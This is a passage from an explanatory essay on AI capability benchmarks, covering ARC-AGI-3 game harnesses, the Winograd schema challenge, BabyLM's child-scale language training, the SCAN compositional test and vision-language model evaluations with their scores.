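OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had good reason to keep its harness simple. In an early test, researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one of these games but left it at 0% on another. Some of the skill evidently came from the harness's designers, and it did not transfer reliably to new games. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on the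 public games by replaying human moves, to show that a high score on them can mean little.

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, supplies a method as well as memory. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored about 99% on the public games, although the researchers used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The model still has to discover the rules, but it doesn't have to think of the method, which is much of what a good experimenter knows.

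OpenAI's settings are different because they contain no advice about games and only let the model keep its earlier reasoning, as ARC Prize's human players could. Memory alone can't explain Astra's results. With the same standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, while Sol had scored 7.78% in July. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 99.9% on the private games, while Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public ones. The harness lets Astra use its full ability, but that ability seems to come from the model.

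Keeping private reasoning probably accounts for only part of the benefit. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and with the preserving harness it scored at least 96.7% even when the effort was set to "none". At that setting it should have had little private reasoning to keep, so compaction presumably accounted for much of the benefit. Surprisingly, with the standard harness Astra scored higher at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

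ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It still says that a future AGI should be able to win with the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. That requirement is reasonable, and Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that notes can help a lot, but human players did not have to meet the same requirement.

### How Astra played

When Astra had to rely on notes, it invented a compact notation for them. In one game with extendable arms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to the arms of colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded where each button was or which way the player was facing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and held more information.

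Astra went further when a harness let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and one for handling moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this tested the model and its software together.

With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It observed that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

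The comparison somewhat favours the machine. A model can think without a time limit before each move, while the testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes a game. The testers also earned their bonus for finishing, so they had little reason to save key presses, and trying a key is often quicker than working out what it will do. Even so, Astra learned each game in context from only a few actions, a remarkable change from DQN's hundreds of hours of practice at Frostbite.

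By Chollet's definition, though, an efficient learner also has to make good use of what it knew before the game began, and an action count doesn't measure that. ARC-AGI-3 compares how much new experience Astra needs on top of its pretraining with how much a person needs on top of a lifetime of experience. Its unusual games make prior practice less useful, but they don't make the two backgrounds equal.

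People were also much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the testers' basic pay was $12.78 per game attempted. ARC Prize estimates that electricity equal to the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. With the standard harness, Astra cost more and scored lower at medium reasoning effort (38.6% for $48,090) than at maximum effort (62.7% for $26,098).

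Better harnesses may reduce the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one from July that scored 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 a game, by writing and checking a program for each game's rules.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it did not claim that Astra had achieved AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

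Determinism makes learning much easier. If a key rotates a container once, it will do so again in the same situation, so a single observation can show what the key does. A person learning to tie a shoelace can make nearly the same movement twice and get a knot the first time and a tangle the second, so they need repeated attempts to tell a bad method from bad luck. A fixed goal also helps. The player has to discover how to win, but the game always moves on to the next level after a win, whereas a conversation has no such signal of success.

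The format also removes most of the difficulty of seeing and moving. The model receives the screen as exact values for each cell, with no blur, shadow or hidden side, and nothing changes until it acts. The designers chose this format to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes.

According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require players to come up with new ideas. This differs from discovering a game's rules, which its designer has already invented.

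## Language: understanding it, and learning it from few words

Language models became fluent by learning to predict the next word. Fluency alone doesn't show whether a model understands what it reads, or explain why it needs far more words than a child does to learn a language. Machines have made far more progress on understanding than on learning from few words.

### The trophy and the suitcase

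In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Readers take "it" to mean the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", they take "it" to mean the suitcase. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis used a similar pair. In one version, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated violence.

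In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued that swapping one word defeats simple tricks. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. Word statistics shouldn't help much either, because the two versions are nearly identical. The answer changes because things don't fit when they are too big or when the container is too small. Levesque and his colleagues thought a program would have to use this knowledge about the world, and that access to a huge collection of text would make little difference.

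They also ruled out sentences with giveaways. If some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a program can tell who "they" are without reading the rest of the sentence, since pills can't be pregnant. In a sentence about a vehicle that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going fast, a delivery truck is better than a racing car, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.

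Such sentences proved hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that Davis wrote about three pairs an hour, and that the standard collection ended at 285 sentences. The only contest took place in 2016, and its first round used 60 pronoun problems from sources such as novels and newspapers. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58%. None qualified for the second round, which would have used actual Winograd schemas. Most entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, so the programs did no better than chance on new ones.

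### How language models passed

Three years later, language models passed using a method with no rules about containers. A model that restores hidden words can estimate how well each candidate fits the blank in "because the ___ is too big". Suppose it gives "trophy" a probability of 60% and "suitcase" 20%. With "small" in place of "big", it gives them 25% and 55%. The tester takes the more probable word each time, and both answers are right.

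In May 2019, Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% accuracy with a pretrained model on 273 of the standard sentences. By November, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) had reported 90.1% after fine-tuning a model on a large set of similar problems. People score around 95%.

Some of this success came from flaws in the test. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs but hardly ever trees, so a model can get the answer from that association. Other researchers found 37 sentences like this among the 273. The schemas had also been on the web for years, and *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 30% of them may be in the training text of Llama and other models.

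Lenient marking also inflated the scores. A model that always answers "the trophy" gets 50% if each sentence is marked separately, but 0% if it must get both sentences of a pair right. When one group of researchers corrected for lenient marking, giveaways and leaks, existing models' scores fell significantly.

### A harder set, and what the defeat meant

Sakaguchi and colleagues had already tried to remove the giveaways automatically. They paid online workers to write 77,000 problems and kept the 53,000 that passed checks by other workers. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 of these and used it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers. Then they trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on 10,000 of the lists, and used each one to predict the answers to the rest.

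Classifiers this simple can't reason about trophies, so a problem they usually get right probably contains a clue that gives away the answer. If 42 out of 50 classifiers get a problem right, that is 84%, above the 75% cut-off, so the problem is a candidate for removal. Each round removed up to 500 of the most predictable problems, and 12,282 remained at the end. One discarded sentence was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a classifier can pick the balls just by matching the mood of the words.

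On the WinoGrande problems that were kept, people scored 94.0%. The best model scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 problems, and 59.4% after training on 800. Larger models narrowed the gap, and *WinoWhat* (2025) gives GPT-4's score as 87.5%. Some of the remaining gap may come from bad questions. Kocijan and colleagues say that WinoGrande's sentences are often flawed and fall far short of Levesque's guidelines.

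Their account of the defeat is unusually frank, given that Davis and Morgenstern had helped create the challenge. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find ingenious techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could crack the problem, and Kocijan was the student who did. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the critics were right and that solving schemas is no substitute for testing common sense.

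Hofstadter was right about the test but only partly right about the techniques. Fine-tuning on pronoun problems was narrow, but developers went on to use pretraining in models that translate, write software and prove theorems. Kocijan and colleagues also list many failures of common sense, but these describe the much weaker models of 2022. Their more durable point is that people's use of common sense to interpret the trophy sentence doesn't show that a machine must use it to get the answer.

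### Where written language still causes trouble

It is harder to say what the best models of late 2026 still get wrong in text, because many published tests used older or smaller models. *Validity*, from February 2026, found that prompting a language model beat other methods on Winograd schemas but did worse on some pronouns in ordinary documents. A schema supplies one pronoun and two candidates for what it refers to, whereas a reader of a real document has to work out which phrases refer to the same thing, often over several sentences. The tests included Llama models, and larger models or different prompts might do better.

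Models also struggle with languages that have little written text. *LingGym* (2025) asked models questions about sentences from such languages and gave them information from reference grammars, the books in which linguists describe how a language works. The models found the questions difficult, but they scored above the 25% expected from guessing even when they saw only the sentence. The grammars are freely available online, so the models had probably been trained on parts of them. Their scores may therefore overstate how well they can work out an unfamiliar language from a description.

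Pragmatics is the study of what people mean beyond what they literally say, as when someone hints that a window should be shut. No automatic check exists for the right reading, which can change with the situation. New tests kept appearing in 2026. *DRInQ* (2026) varies the context around an indirect remark, and *PILAPS* (2026) covers several kinds of pragmatic inference in two languages. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tests unstated constraints in questions. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash around the corner should drive, because the car has to get there.

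These tests show that researchers don't consider the matter settled, but not that the newest models fail. Text may now be a smaller problem than vision, since visual perception accounted for most wrong answers on Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 set of questions that people find easy.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to a 2017 estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). That makes 10 to 35 million by the age of five. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) put the figure higher, at about 50 million, and note that several studies find children handle grammar much as adults do by that age. By the 2017 estimate, children hear 26 to 91 million words by the age of 13, so 100 million is a generous estimate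 for a whole childhood.

Language models train on far more words than children hear. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. According to BabyLM, a research competition, that is more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

Chinchilla is now old, and the leading American developers don't publish the size of their training sets. Alibaba does for some models, and reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 27 trillion words. That is 270,000 times the 100 million words in a childhood, and 540,000 times as many as a five-year-old who has heard 50 million words.

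The ratio exaggerates the difference in sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different knowledge. Qwen3 was trained on more than a hundred languages as well as mathematics and computer code, and it can write software, which a five-year-old can't. A fairer comparison would train a model on as many words as a child hears and test it on what the child can do.

### Training on a child's share of words

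BabyLM has run such a comparison every year since 2023. Teams may train a model on at most 100 million words in its Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. The official collection mixes transcribed speech to children, other conversations, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopaedia articles. The rules also limit how often a model can train on the same text (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Counting repeats, the limit is 1 billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small, ten times the size of the collection in each case.

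The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual adults agree with the expected answer nearly 90% of the time, and their combined judgement agrees with it 96% of the time.

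GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, achieved the best result that Bazin and colleagues report, scoring 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. It learns both by predicting the next word and by restoring hidden words, where it can use the text on either side. A standard model that only predicted the next word scored 75% after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT's scores predate the limit on rereading. In May 2026 the best English score on the new leaderboard was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

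Most of the successful entries changed the model's design or its training task. In 2025 the Strict-Small winner for language tasks hid words the model predicted poorly more often than words it predicted well. The Strict winner was a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct text with varying amounts hidden. But *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) shows that no new Strict entry beat the versions of GPT-BERT that the organisers had trained for comparison. The most popular idea, presenting text in order of difficulty, hasn't produced consistent gains.

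An AI system led the Strict-Small leaderboard on September 8, 2026. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how their system, the Qiushi Engine, read the literature, devised methods and ran the experiments itself. One of its ideas addresses a problem with training models to guess hidden words. If a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can often guess a missing word from its neighbours without keeping track of the key. The system therefore hid more of the nearby clues, so that the model had to use earlier parts of the text. This raised the overall score only slightly, from 42.02 to 42.25. The best entry from another team scored 41.80.

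That overall score averages nine different measures, including how well a model predicts people's reading times, so it isn't a percentage of English learned. The separate results are more informative. Yang and colleagues compared ten models, which scored between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5%. Models trained on 100 million words also learn little about the world. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best Strict score on a test of elementary knowledge was 59.54%, where guessing would give 50%.

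Models of this size also cannot learn from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the attention mechanism behind in-context learning appears only after a model has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or roughly 1.9 to 3.8 billion words. A Strict model may read at most 1 billion words, counting repeats. A model therefore needs to read far more text than a child hears before it can learn a new fact from one sentence in its input. Models trained on 100 million words are also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

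### One child's head camera

Children learn a word like "ball" by hearing it while looking at a ball, or somewhere near one, rather than from transcripts. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much a model could learn from this kind of experience. Their data came from a camera that one child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, covering about 1% of the child's waking hours, provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

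One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Like a prototypical network, the model treated these lists as positions in space. Training moved a frame and an utterance closer together if they occurred at the same time, and pushed mismatched ones apart. If the word "ball" occurs with many different scenes, the ball is often the only thing they share, so the word ends up near pictures of balls.

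The researchers then gave the model a word and four frames, one of which showed the object. Across 22 words, it chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67% without further training. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so they no longer matched the frames, the score fell almost to chance, which is good evidence that the model had learned from the pairing. The original model scored only 35% on plain pictures of 64 kinds of object, most of which looked quite different from the ones in the child's home.

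The experiment shows that a general learning method can begin to connect nouns with objects using a small part of one child's experience, but not that a model can learn language this way. The model received transcripts already divided into words, and the test didn't cover grammar. A typical two-year-old can say a few hundred words, including many, such as "more" and "gone", that don't name objects.

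### Using a new verb at once

A child who learns that "to zup" means to spin on one leg can immediately follow "zup twice" or "clap and then zup", despite never having heard either. This is compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. It lets the child learn a new verb from one lesson, instead of needing one for every sentence the verb might appear in.

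In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni wanted machines to learn new concepts through communication about as fast as a person with similar knowledge. They proposed a simulated world in which a scripted teacher gives the learner tasks and rewards. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni simplified that world's navigation commands and turned them into a test called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "walk twice" and must write the matching actions, WALK WALK. The test's 20,910 commands combine a few verbs with words such as "left", "twice" and "after".

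When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best overall network got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained networks on the command "jump" by itself, which taught them the word's meaning, and on every command without "jump", including "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice". On longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", even the best network got only about 1% right.

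The training examples fitted both the rule that "twice" repeats any verb and the rule that it repeats only walking, running and looking. People favour the first so strongly that they hardly notice the second. The networks had no such inductive bias, and they had seen "jump" only as a complete command. This weakness did not show in the 99.8% score, because a random split lets every verb appear in training with nearly every other word.

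Lake and Baroni answered their own challenge in 2023 with *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a standard network on 100,000 small made-up languages, so that it practised working out new words from a few examples and combining them. They compared it with 25 people on invented words, one of which might stand for a red circle and another for "repeat three times". After 14 examples, people got 81% of the new combinations right and the network got 82%. A version trained for SCAN also handled the new verb almost perfectly.

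Neural networks can therefore acquire this bias without built-in grammar rules, which was once in serious doubt. But the network still failed completely when SCAN required longer sequences of actions than it had practised, which its training hadn't covered. Researchers had also designed 100,000 lessons specifically to teach it this bias, and parents don't give children such lessons. Large models seem to pick up much of the bias from ordinary pretraining. GPT-6 Astra had to combine new symbols in ways it had never seen to use the notation it invented for its ARC-AGI-3 notes.

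### Why children need fewer words

Noam Chomsky argued that children can learn a language from few words because they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. The classic example is turning a statement into a question. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front. That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hardly ever make this mistake. They seem to use a rule based on the structure of the sentence, and move the "is" that belongs to the main clause. Simple questions fit both rules, and Chomsky argued that children hear too few complicated ones to learn which rule is right.

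Small language models have trouble learning the structural rule for forming questions. Networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children failed to follow it. In another experiment, a next-word model trained on 10 million words scored barely above chance at forming questions, and it did no better with 50 million, roughly what a five-year-old has heard. Much larger models form such questions correctly, so a general learner can learn the rule from text. Some researchers conclude that language models have refuted Chomsky. Bazin and colleagues answer that this doesn't follow, because his argument was about what a child could learn from a child's experience. They add that the small models' failures don't prove Chomsky right either, since a better general learner might still succeed.

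Other researchers think that children need fewer words because they also see what people are talking about, and adults respond to what they say. Vong's experiment supports this for nouns, but BabyLM has found no benefit so far. Choshen and colleagues report that none of the entries that trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' own models, and that none of those that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the best text-only entries. These are weak tests of the idea, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's everyday surroundings, and the organisers accept that the image data they supplied may have held the models back. *The BabyVLM Workshop*, at the 2026 NeurIPS conference, was set up partly to launch a competition for models that learn from more realistic sights and sounds.

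Evidence also suggests that sight and special attention from adults cannot fully explain how children learn language. Children blind from birth learn to talk, usually with no more than modest delays. Tsimane children in Bolivia learn their language despite hearing very little speech addressed to them. For models, the kind of text seems to matter little. Two copies of the same model, one trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia text, got the same BLiMP score. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently.

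The third explanation is that current training wastes much of the information in text. The best evidence for this comes from BabyLM's own comparison models. On the average of the 2025 language tests, the standard next-word model scored 49.1 with 10 million words and 55.4 with 100 million. The best version of GPT-BERT scored 57.3 with 10 million. A better training method therefore raised the score more than a tenfold increase in text did, with no innate grammar, pictures or teacher. Wilcox (2025) likewise concludes from the first BabyLM competition that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by mechanisms plausible in a person.

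Inefficient training probably explains a large part of the gap, but these gains don't show what children do differently. GPT-BERT was trained on the same text ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. It also predicted hidden words using the words that came after them, which a listener hasn't heard yet when someone is still speaking. And a better training method is a better inductive bias, so this explanation is closer to Chomsky's than it first appears. The remaining disagreement is over whether children's bias is specific to language or also helps them learn about other things, such as cups, dogs and shoelaces.

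## Vision: reading simple pictures and inferring what a scene implies

A person looking at a picture of a kitchen table can see that a cup stands in front of the jug, and can also infer that somebody left in the middle of breakfast. In autumn 2026 researchers published a large test of each skill. The best models made few mistakes when reading what a picture contains, though they tended to repeat them. They were far behind people at inferring what a picture implies.

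### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model has to turn a picture into something a language model can process. The leading developers don't publish their designs, but LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, shows a common method. It shrinks the picture to fit a square of 336 × 336 pixels, then cuts the square into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch starts out as 588 numbers.

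A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. At first, each number in the vector is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In a grey patch of 2 × 2 pixels, for example, the two on the left might have a brightness of 0.9 and the two on the right 0.1. Adding the left pixels and subtracting the right ones gives 1.6, which indicates a vertical edge. Adding the top pixels and subtracting the bottom ones gives 0, so there is no horizontal edge. The encoder also records each patch's position in the picture. Its attention layers then combine information from different patches, so that a curved rim in one and a handle in another can together indicate a cup.

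A small network converts the vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the 576 converted vectors and the question, but not the original pixels, and writes its answer one token at a time.

Models can lose visual detail at several points. If a phone photo 4,032 pixels wide is shrunk to 336, letters that were 36 pixels high become 3 pixels high, too small for anyone to read. Newer models accept much larger pictures, often by cutting them into tiles, but more tiles mean more vectors and more computation. Videos lose even more detail because most models receive only a sample of the frames. If a model receives 500 frames from a 20-minute film, it gets one every 2.4 seconds, and a handkerchief can fall to the floor between two frames.

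The encoder can also lose a detail that is clearly visible in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. The caption "a dog on a lawn" fits whichever way the dog is facing, so training does little to make CLIP record the direction. If two pictures produce nearly identical vectors, the language model can hardly distinguish them, even with more reasoning.

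### Naming objects, and the "blind" tests of 2024

Computer vision's first great success was in the ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories described the main object in a photograph. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of about 15%, while the next best entry had 26%. By 2015 the best networks were below 4%, compared with about 5% for a person who had trained for the task. But the contest didn't require programs to work out how objects were arranged, and the label "cup" doesn't teach a network whether the cup is in front of the jug.

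Several tests in 2024 showed how much this left out. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Shengbang Tong and colleagues found pairs of pictures that looked clearly different to people but had nearly the same CLIP vector, then asked about the difference, such as which way a dog was facing. A model had to answer correctly for both pictures to get credit, so guessing would score 25%. People scored about 96%, while GPT-4V, OpenAI's best vision model at the time, scored 39%. On *BLINK*, a collection of tasks such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera, people again scored about 96%, while GPT-4V scored 51% and guessing would score 38%. *Vision language models are blind* tested four leading models on tasks such as saying whether two circles overlapped, and they averaged less than 60%.

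The title exaggerates, since models that describe photographs fluently aren't blind. They received a rough description of the picture and filled in the rest from what pictures usually contain.

### Easy questions in families of four

By November 2026, models rarely failed simple visual questions outright, so researchers at Google tested whether models could answer such questions every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy prompts, 316 of which included a picture. One picture shows a group of coffee mugs, and the models had to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign in several colours, and the models had to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

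The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that test the same skill but change the names, layout or other surface details. In the neon sign's family, for example, each prompt has a different picture and asks for the colours of particular letters in it.

The researchers collected embarrassing mistakes by models that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to get each new question wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, need no expertise, and make a model's failure look absurd. At least one model had to fail the variants too. Four people then tried each original question, and if fewer than three got it right, the researchers dropped the whole family, meaning the question and its variants.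 They dropped many more families after finding ambiguous questions, wrong answers or variants that weren't faithful to the original, which left 136 of 315.

### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

Each model tried every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues use two measures that look alike but mean nearly opposite things. Let *n* be the number of tries, *c* the number that were correct, and C(*n*, *k*) the number of ways to choose *k* tries out of *n*. Then:

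pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If someone picks *k* of the *n* tries at random, pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of those *k* is correct, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* are correct. When *k* = 1, both equal the share of correct tries, *c*/*n*.

Suppose a model gets a prompt right five times out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries. All 15 include at least one correct try, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 contain only correct tries, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

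The family measures combine the four prompts. Family pass@4 is the probability of at least one success in 16 tries, four at each prompt, and family pass^4 is the probability that all 16 succeed:

family pass@*k* = 1 − Π (1 − pass@*k*)

family pass^*k* = Π pass^*k*

The symbol Π means multiplying the values for the four prompts. If a model gets three prompts right on all six tries and the fourth on five of six, its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%, so a single mistake in 24 tries lowers the score by two-thirds.

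The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and all five had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop is inevitable, because small error rates compound. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four tries in a row right about 92% of the time (0.98^4). Family pass^4 needs sixteen correct tries, so the expected score is about 72% (0.98^16). The table compares each model's observed score with the score calculated this way from its real one-try accuracy, *p*.

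| Model | One try (*p*) | *p*^16 | *p*^4 | Observed family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 91% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 88% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 76% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 31% | 25.6% |

The observed scores are far above *p*^16 and close to *p*^4, as if a model had only about one independent chance to fail on each prompt instead of four. A model that gets a prompt wrong once will therefore probably get it wrong again, but failing one prompt is little help in predicting whether it will fail the others in the family.

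GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four tries, and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. It therefore got about a dozen of the 544 prompts wrong nearly every time, and nearly all the others right every time.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. That seems too generous. Family pass@4 requires only one success in 16 tries spread over four prompts, so a model can score 100% while failing some of the pictures every time. Astra can evidently count or compare colours in general, but it can't do so in certain pictures, even after repeated tries. Weaker models are more erratic. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed six times out of six, and half from prompts it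 sometimes got right.

Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and 78 of the 108 tries at it were wrong. The family's other three prompts had only 11 wrong tries combined. Reviewers had checked that the prompt most models failed was clear and its answer correct, so models from several companies most likely misread something in the picture in the same way.

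### Why more reasoning doesn't help much

Mistakes in reading pictures caused 73% of all wrong answers, though only 58% of prompts included a picture. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 173 of the 303 cases where a model failed a prompt by miscounting, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Objects that overlapped or were partly hidden, like keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly led to errors. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model agreed with it 84% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

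Developers can usually raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer before it answers, but the gain can be small on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, and from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. Averaged over the 18 models, more reasoning added 28.5 points on following awkward constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects. Some models got worse, including Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose score on visual tasks fell from 62.1% at low effort to 47.9% at its highest.

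One would expect this if the encoder has lost or blurred the relevant detail before reasoning begins. A model can check an addition by redoing it, but when it recounts the keys it uses the same vectors as before. However, GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.5 points on visual tasks from extra reasoning, so some of the information was in its vectors and took more reasoning to extract.

Kelly and colleagues also found a pattern that resembles Moravec's paradox. Across 19 kinds of question, people tended to do worst where models did best, with a correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. But the researchers had excluded questions that were easy for every model, which produces the kind of sample Narayanan warned about. A logic question that a model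 can still get wrong in 2026 is likely to be fiddly, and people also make mistakes on fiddly questions. Counting questions can be simpler, because a model may miscount even the mugs in a plain photograph. The pattern is probably real for these questions, but the selection may have made it stronger.

People weren't perfect on the exam either. On the 136 original questions that the researchers kept, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' one-try scores. Even that figure is slightly high, because the researchers had removed the questions that two or more of the four people failed. Nobody asked people to answer the variants or repeat their answers, so there is no human family pass^4. If a person's slips were independent, they would get four such questions in a row right only 68% of the time (0.908^4). It is reasonable to expect 16 perfect answers from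 software that people want to rely on, but most people might not meet that standard.

### What the picture doesn't show

GPT-6 Astra, which got 96.8% of tries right on that exam, got little more than half right on a test published a month earlier. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer things that a picture or video implies without showing them. Its 522 tasks use 288 images and 234 video clips totalling 17.6 hours. Human reviewers removed any question that a sharp close-up would answer immediately, that needed expert knowledge, or that had a debatable answer. Of the 3,466 questions that annotators wrote, 15% were kept.

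One question shows a photograph of a stop sign and a shop with a "WAL-MART" sign, and asks whether the letter T would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, because the T is directly above the stop sign in the photograph. The correct answer is no, because the two are in different places in the street and only line up from the camera's position.

Another shows 30 seconds of a rugby match and asks which team probably won. After the final whistle, several players in white raise both arms, while the players in black and red stand with their arms down and shoulders slumped. Claude Opus 5 chose the team in black and red on all three attempts. In one, it said a kneeling player in white had the posture of someone who had just lost.

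Models answer in their own words, and another model marks each answer against a list of required points. An answer has to include all of them, though 71.5% of the tasks have only one. Twenty people did the tasks under the same rules and scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models in the paper, with 53.6%. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored in the four categories.

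| Category | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause (what happened before, what happens next) | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% |
| Space and physics (what fits, what someone can reach or see) | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| Social understanding (intentions, roles, unwritten rules) | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| Abstract and contextual (patterns, consequences of a change) | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
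| All tasks | 93.1% | 53.6% | 44.6% |

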